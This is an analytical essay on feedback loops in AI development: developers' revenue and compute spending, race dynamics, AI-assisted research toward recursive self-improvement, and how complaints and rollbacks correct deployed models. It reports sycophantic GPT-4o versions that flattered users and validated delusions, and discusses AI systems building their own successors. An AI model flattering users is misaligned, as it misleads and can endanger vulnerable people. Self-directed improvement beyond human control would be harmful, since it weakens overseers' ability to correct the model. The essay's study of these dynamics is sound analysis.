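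These accounts can't separate the effect of the models from that of the price cuts and new products. OpenAI could measure the models' effect by giving random groups of customers different models at the same price and comparing what they spend.

OpenAI's main rival is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells mostly to businesses. The latest figures for the two companies are:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
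|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion (unnamed source) | $16.96 billion (company) |
| Growth over the previous quarter | Nearly 50% (unnamed source) | About 47% (company) |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | About $13.5 billion (press reports) | $0.57 billion (company) |
| Annualised revenue | $50 billion in November (unnamed sources) | About $68 billion (third quarter times four) |

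Auditors don't normally check quarterly figures like these. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic's lead may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Run rates based on unnamed sources can also be far off. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, about $20 billion more than the later reports give for the same time. The lower figure of about $50 billion fits the other evidence better. OpenAI says its run rate grew by more than 70 percent during the third quarter. A rise from $29 billion to $50 billion would match that growth and bring in about $10 billion over the quarter, the revenue that Bloomberg reported.

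More users don't always bring much more money. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the share who pay at 8.5 percent. Every answer uses computing power, so a free user costs the company money unless they see advertisements, provide useful data or eventually subscribe. Advertising in ChatGPT began in February 2026 and has reached an annualised $3 billion, about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue run rate.

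### From revenue to computing power

Developers have so far spent far more on growth than they have earned. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, but its operating loss in 2025 was $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In November 2026 the company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

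Much of this money is already committed. Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $269 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, including about $114.5 billion from Google, at least $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. It must pay for many parts of these agreements whether or not it uses the capacity. All three companies also resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

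Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so some of the money they invest returns to them as cloud revenue. If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud computing, Amazon's cloud revenue rises by $10 billion, although none of that money came from outside customers. That growth may encourage Amazon to build more data centres.

The cloud companies' spending plans for 2026, in billions of dollars, come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*:

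| | January plan | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

These totals cover all long-lived equipment and buildings, including Amazon's warehouses, so not all of the money goes to AI. Much of the computing capacity will also serve customers who never train a large model.

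The four companies can't keep raising their spending this fast from their own earnings. From January to September 2026 they spent $496.7 billion, almost as much as the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Spending had grown by about 93 percent in a year and cash by 24 percent. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave a shortfall of about $163 billion for lenders or shareholders to cover.

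### From computing power to a better model

More computing power generally makes language models better, but each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount. If each new generation of models costs three times as much to build as the last and brings in three times as much revenue, the company can keep going at the same pace. If revenue only doubles, the company must slow down, borrow, or find a cheaper way to improve its models. Faster chips and better training methods lower the cost, and AI-assisted research may lower it further.

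Nobody outside the companies can calculate the gain of this loop, but Anthropic's accounts provide limited evidence of its direction. The company's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue therefore grew by about $6.8 billion and then by $5.4 billion, whereas an accelerating loop would add more each round. But a quarter is much shorter than one full cycle of the loop, and a shortage of computing power may have limited sales, so these figures can't rule out faster growth later.

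### Whether usage data give a lasting advantage

Companies often describe a further loop, the "data flywheel", in which more users produce more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. If this loop were strong, the developer with the most users would be hard to catch.

Developers train on some usage data, such as thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI and heart reactions at Meta. But the highest-paying customers often contribute the least data. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, but it excluded business customers, who provide most of its revenue. OpenAI also excludes business customers' data by default.

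A large audience helps a developer most with rare requests. If a problem comes up once in a million conversations, a developer with a million conversations has about one example of it, while a developer with 100 million has about 100. The extra data is less useful for finding out which of two styles of answer users prefer. A million votes give a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, and reducing it to about 0.01 with 100 million votes makes no practical difference.

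Economists have found limited returns to data in older businesses. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues found in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019) that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, though by less and less, while data on more products generally didn't help. Chiou and Tucker found little evidence in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017) that search results became less accurate when search engines kept users' records for a shorter time. A chatbot log may be more informative than a click, since it can contain a whole problem and the user's corrections.

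Leading AI models are also replaced quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2026 that a leading model kept its position for a median of about seven weeks. Some of the replacements may come from the same developer, so this is weaker evidence against the flywheel than Anthropic's rise. ChatGPT had an enormous audience years before Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's, and the data from that audience did not keep OpenAI ahead. Programmers' use of Claude may still have given Anthropic an advantage in coding, where it was especially successful.

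Some of the most useful data belong to customers. Pinterest told investors that it had trained open models, which anyone can download and adapt, on its own data. This cut the cost of some operations by more than 92 percent compared with closed models, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026). In such cases, customers use their own data to help them stop paying the leading developers.

### How rivals' loops affect each other

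When one developer releases a better model, its rivals lose customers unless they respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two developers sets its pace of development in every round at 1 unit plus 0.6 of its own previous pace and 0.3 of its rival's. The combined loop has a gain of 0.9, and both developers settle at a pace of 10. Without the rivalry, each would settle at 2.5. If only one of them stopped reacting to its rival, it would settle at 2.5 and the other would slow to about 4.4, even without imitating that restraint.

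OpenAI spent most of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in the business market. It released new models, cut prices, and introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range. Price cuts put pressure on rivals, but they also reduce the revenue from a given amount of use, so a company that halves its price has to sell twice as much to earn the same amount.

Rivals also compete for investors. One investor told the Financial Times that Anthropic's share sale had hurt OpenAI most, because both companies were asking many of the same people for money. A rival's success can therefore put more pressure on a developer to respond while leaving it less money to do so.

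### Whether competition weakens caution

A developer that delays a release for safety reasons loses sales to its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to the public. A six-week delay could use up most of the time that a typical model spends in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few lightly regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money are likely to produce the worst outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this argument, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute.

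A preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models a race between two players. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize. Both may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the player behind sprints to catch up. A larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreement. Short-lived leads should make winning a single round less valuable, but developers may still race if they think a future lead could become permanent.

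There is some evidence that commercial pressure has affected developers' decisions. OpenAI released the flattering HH version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, partly because users came back to it more often. The company later declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and some developers have loosened their safety commitments. But a company without rivals would also want more users, so these cases don't show how much of the pressure came from competition.

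Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes this idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice just to get the job. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race for more powerful AI while trying to raise standards, when it could raise them from second place.

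On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). Its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At a market value of roughly $1.4 trillion, that is a gain of nearly $100 billion. But unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and may have contributed to the rise. The brokerage Wedbush also expected the delay to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so investors may have thought it would cost almost nothing.

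Legal liability gives developers another reason to be careful, but it weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 trillion can pay for an accident that costs $10 billion. If the company caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay at most a tenth, and its shareholders would lose no more than they would from a $1 trillion accident. Insurance may not cover the rest. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's share filing warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

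### Limits on supply and demand

AI companies can add computing power only as fast as other industries can supply what data centres need. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and a new data centre may wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. When such supplies are short, some of the extra spending raises prices instead of adding capacity, so spending figures can exaggerate the growth in computing power. Microsoft's $5 billion spending cut in October happened because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

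Demand has limits too. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay, and cheaper open models make it harder to raise prices for those who do. Businesses have adopted AI at different speeds. Over 30 percent of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, spent at least $100,000 each on Anthropic's models in the year to September 2026. The rest spent less or nothing, though some use its rivals.

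Spending by Anthropic's existing customers has grown at a rate that can't last. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, and another year at that rate would bring them to about 81 times their original spending.

The success of AI products can also reduce the profits that pay for data centres. Google's managers acknowledge that AI answers and its chatbot, Gemini, don't yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If users move from search to AI faster than Google learns to make money from AI, Google has less cash for data centres. This balancing loop may weaken if advertising in AI answers improves.

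### Investment based on expected revenue

If developers could spend only what they had earned, current sales would limit the loop. Suppose that spending 10 percent more on a model eventually raises revenue by 6 percent. A company that then raised its spending by the same 6 percent would have a loop gain of 0.6. But if the extra revenue led investors to expect much more, and they funded a 12 percent increase in spending, the gain would be 1.2. Growth would then depend on investors' expectations as well as on what customers pay.

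Small changes in investors' expectations can greatly change what a company is worth. In a standard formula, investors who require a return of r and expect profits to grow at a rate g for ever will pay 1/(r − g) dollars for each dollar of annual profit. With a required return of 10 percent and expected growth of 8 percent, they pay $50. If they lower their growth forecast to 7 percent, they pay about $33. A company that relies on selling shares then raises a third less from the same number of shares, even if its customers haven't changed their behaviour.

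The loop can also reverse. When investors lower their expectations, they invest less, so developers have less computing power for the next model. That model may be weaker and bring in less revenue, which seems to confirm the investors' doubts. Both high and low expectations can be self-fulfilling in this way, at least for a while.

Expectations fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details. In September, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report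 based on six unnamed people. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) notes that they largely kept their spending plans, so lower expectations had not yet slowed construction much.

OpenAI is more exposed to such a reversal than Anthropic. It expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing unnamed people who spoke to The Information, reports that it also expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. If OpenAI started that year at a run rate of $50 billion, its revenue would have to grow by about 12 percent a month to total $105 billion, and its run rate would reach about $190 billion by the end of the year.

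OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, enough for about three years at the expected rate of spending. But if its revenue stayed at $50 billion and its costs did not change, it would use up $95 billion a year, and the cash would last about 16 months. It could save some money by serving fewer users or training smaller models, but it has reportedly committed to spending about $750 billion on computing power by the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year if spread over four years.

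## AI systems used to build better AI systems

Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write much of the code for its successors. If each new model speeds up their work, the next one may arrive sooner. People often call this loop recursive self-improvement.

People disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" covers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

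Even if AI research were fully automated, progress could still slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Research effort and harder problems

Let A stand for the quality of a developer's software, meaning its model designs and training methods rather than its chips. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A doubled about every nine months.

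The standard equation for such progress comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · L^λ

Here L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. With an invented λ of 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 52 percent, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. With a β of 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 24 percent unless effort increases. Economists have found that steady growth requires ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up under these conditions, for instance if more people work in parallel and share their methods.

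Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If the first doubling of A takes a year, the next nine go as follows:

| λ − β | Time for each further doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 13% shorter than the last | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
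| 0 | unchanged | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer than the last | 42 months | 20 years |

With a difference of +0.2, the equation gives an infinite A after 7.7 years. No real software could reach that, so something would have to weaken the loop first. With a difference of −0.2, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

The gain of this loop is λ/β. A lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually puts A about λ/β percent above where it would otherwise be, and in this example a 1 percent increase in A raises effort by 1 percent. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the gain is 1.5.

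### Computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers spend much of their budget testing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a third of the cost of developing leading models goes to researchers' pay. By another estimate, 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

A better model can supply more ideas and code, but not more chips. Economists often assume that if an input accounts for a third of the cost, 1 percent more of it raises output by a third of a percent. If labour had that share, and AI multiplied only labour while computing power stayed fixed, the effective λ in the example would drop from 0.6 to 0.2. λ minus β would then fall from +0.2 to −0.2, and the loop would slow rather than accelerate.

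That calculation assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments, for example by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them. If it can't, the gain is even smaller. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

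Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers there are. Ten automated researchers can run ten experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on the result of another can't start until that one finishes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that such limits could delay very fast growth even after research is fully automated.

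AI can speed up progress only temporarily if it improves some parts of AI development but not others. For example, if training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's computing needs would only halve the total. Further progress would then depend on improving the other process without AI's help.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

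In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller, because writing more code doesn't necessarily make a program better.

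Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used standard economic models to estimate how eight times as much code would affect research. He calculates that each researcher's total output more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. For example, if Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, half of the increase disappears.

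In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

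Some of Anthropic's other results come from tests of particular research skills:

- **Making code faster.** Claude had to speed up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 managed about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with, so real training runs would not become 52 times faster.
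- **Choosing the next step.** The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked a model what it would have done. A Claude judge that had seen how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.
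- **Running a whole project.** Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with 23 percent for two people in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

These results suggest that Claude is much better at reaching a fixed goal than at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. If the second test had contained equal numbers of good and bad human choices, researchers would probably still have done better than Claude.

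#### A scale for automation

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which grades tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

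According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade.

An index like this can rise quickly without a comparable change in the work. If many tasks are just below AL4, a slightly better model can raise them all to AL4 in a few months. Claude may also misjudge its own contribution. And Claude can lead a task without making research much faster. Even if those tasks took up 26 percent of all working time and Claude reduced that to zero, research as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

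#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

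By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median user among the researchers consumed more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

But these figures measure how much work the agents do, not how useful it is. By this measure, four agents that repeat the same mistake all day do more work than one that solves the problem in an hour. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

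OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since records began in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so AI agents may not account for the whole increase.

### From more code to finished work

The loop has a high gain only if improvements in individual tasks speed up progress overall. Anthropic has found that human review limits how quickly it can use the code that Claude writes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes up 40 percent of a project and becomes eight times as fast, the project finishes only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would finish only about 1.67 times as fast.

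In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among software developers. AI raised their coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Amdahl's law would predict this result if coding made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast. Some of the extra activity may also have been small changes that contributed little.

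The step that most limits the speed of development can change. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change before it is merged. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's public website. If automated review becomes reliable enough to replace most human review, the next slowest step will limit development instead, which may be choosing what to build or waiting for experiments.

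Programmers can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks for which they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, and in METR's 2026 survey technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The trial is therefore poor evidence about today's tools, but it still gives good reason to distrust surveys, including Anthropic's.

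### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A more direct test is whether the models are improving faster. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported no sustained doubling of pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

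Anthropic was less certain than its August statement suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. Its team spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence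 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't include every source of uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR's own plausible range is 1.3 to 3. The tests mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

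METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. This attribution is less certain than the acceleration itself, because there is no version of Anthropic without AI tools to compare against.

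Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

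Even a true doubling of pace wouldn't show that the loop's gain is above 1. If research effort from people and chips grows steadily, a loop with a gain of 0.5 also eventually doubles the growth rate of A, which then levels off. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the pace keeps rising while other inputs grow no faster than before. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

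### Estimates of the loop's gain

Cunningham and colleagues have published a rough estimate of how much AI progress must increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which implies that in the long run 1 percent more effort yields about 1 percent more software efficiency. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, or about 15 percent more effort per point. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

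They then compare this threshold with reported gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. If AI gave engineers no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released and made them four times as productive by Opus 4.8, each point added about 9 percent to their productivity. That is below the threshold, so the researchers conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet. The actual gain per point was probably even smaller, because they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and because research effort also includes experiments that AI didn't speed up.

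These numbers imply a gain of about 0.56, but it changes a lot with the assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues list several other published estimates of how fast software improves. Keeping their remaining figures the same gives the following gains:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Gain if AI made research 4 times as productive | Gain if AI made research 2 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
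| 2.5 times | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The tenfold estimate covers all stages of training, while the threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage. If the tenfold estimate is right and staff reports are accurate, the loop may already be self-sustaining. The paper's conclusion is therefore much less certain than the single comparison of 9 percent with 15 percent suggests.

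An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model in October made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that increase would exceed the threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company.

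### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Eth and Davidson argue in a 2025 report that fully automated research could set off runaway progress even without more chips, because the returns to software research might be high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the historical evidence as showing that software progress did not sustain itself without AI's help, but they agree that a strong enough contribution from AI could change this.

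Researchers disagree about whether software can keep improving without more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that new training methods had helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better method makes no difference until the developer has enough computing power to use it, so automated researchers might discover many excellent methods that nobody could yet use. But developers have been buying more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed number. Past progress may therefore understate how much software could improve without more chips.

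AI could also become very good at the work needed to improve AI without becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future, especially in programming, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A narrow acceleration could still spread if it led to a general discovery, such as a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

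Economic growth could make up for a research loop that is too weak to accelerate progress by itself. In a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), better AI raises output, which pays for more computing power and data, and the strengths of the research and economic loops add up. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops contributed 0.5, the total would be 1.1, enough for progress to accelerate. The economic loops would take longer to have an effect, though.

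Forecasters also disagree. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent probability that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 8 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers in September and hoped that the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

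Developers could measure the most uncertain part of the gain directly by giving some randomly chosen research teams the newest model and others the previous one, keeping computing power equal, and comparing the improvements each group finds over several months. The trial would need many teams, because an effect of 15 percent per index point is small compared with the ordinary differences between research projects. Developers would also have to stop teams with the newer model from sharing its discoveries with the others, which would slow the research being measured.

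## How complaints, pauses and laws correct a deployed system

Commercial growth and AI-assisted research push developers to release stronger models sooner. Complaints, lawsuits, internal alarms and laws can act as balancing loops that push the other way. A correction takes four steps: someone detects the problem, someone with authority decides that it matters, the developer acts, and someone checks whether the action worked. A failure at any step can leave the problem in place. Even when every step works, the correction arrives late, so it can overshoot.

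### ChatGPT after the April 2025 rollback

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering HH version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it went back to GG, an earlier version that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so it had no routine way to measure whether GG was good enough. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

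In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Two months later, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* recounts that OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again after a swift backlash.

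In mid-October, Altman wrote that ChatGPT could be friendlier because OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could now choose a personality for it, such as "candid" or "friendly". The same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

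OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said this would let it focus on the models most people used, and that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. That figure understates the model's appeal, because free users had lost access to it in August. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*, also points to several wrongful-death lawsuits that mention GPT-4o.

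More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o. Developers could still build the model into their own products, but OpenAI planned to shut down the earliest version on 23 October 2026. That month, campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish the model's parameters so that it could remain available without the company, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

### Overshoot or a change of aims

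ChatGPT became more flattering in the spring of 2025, less flattering in August and warmer again in October. This resembles a delayed controller, which overshoots its target because it acts on old readings. OpenAI may have spent the summer responding to the spring's problems, made GPT-5 colder than it intended, and then had to make it warmer again.

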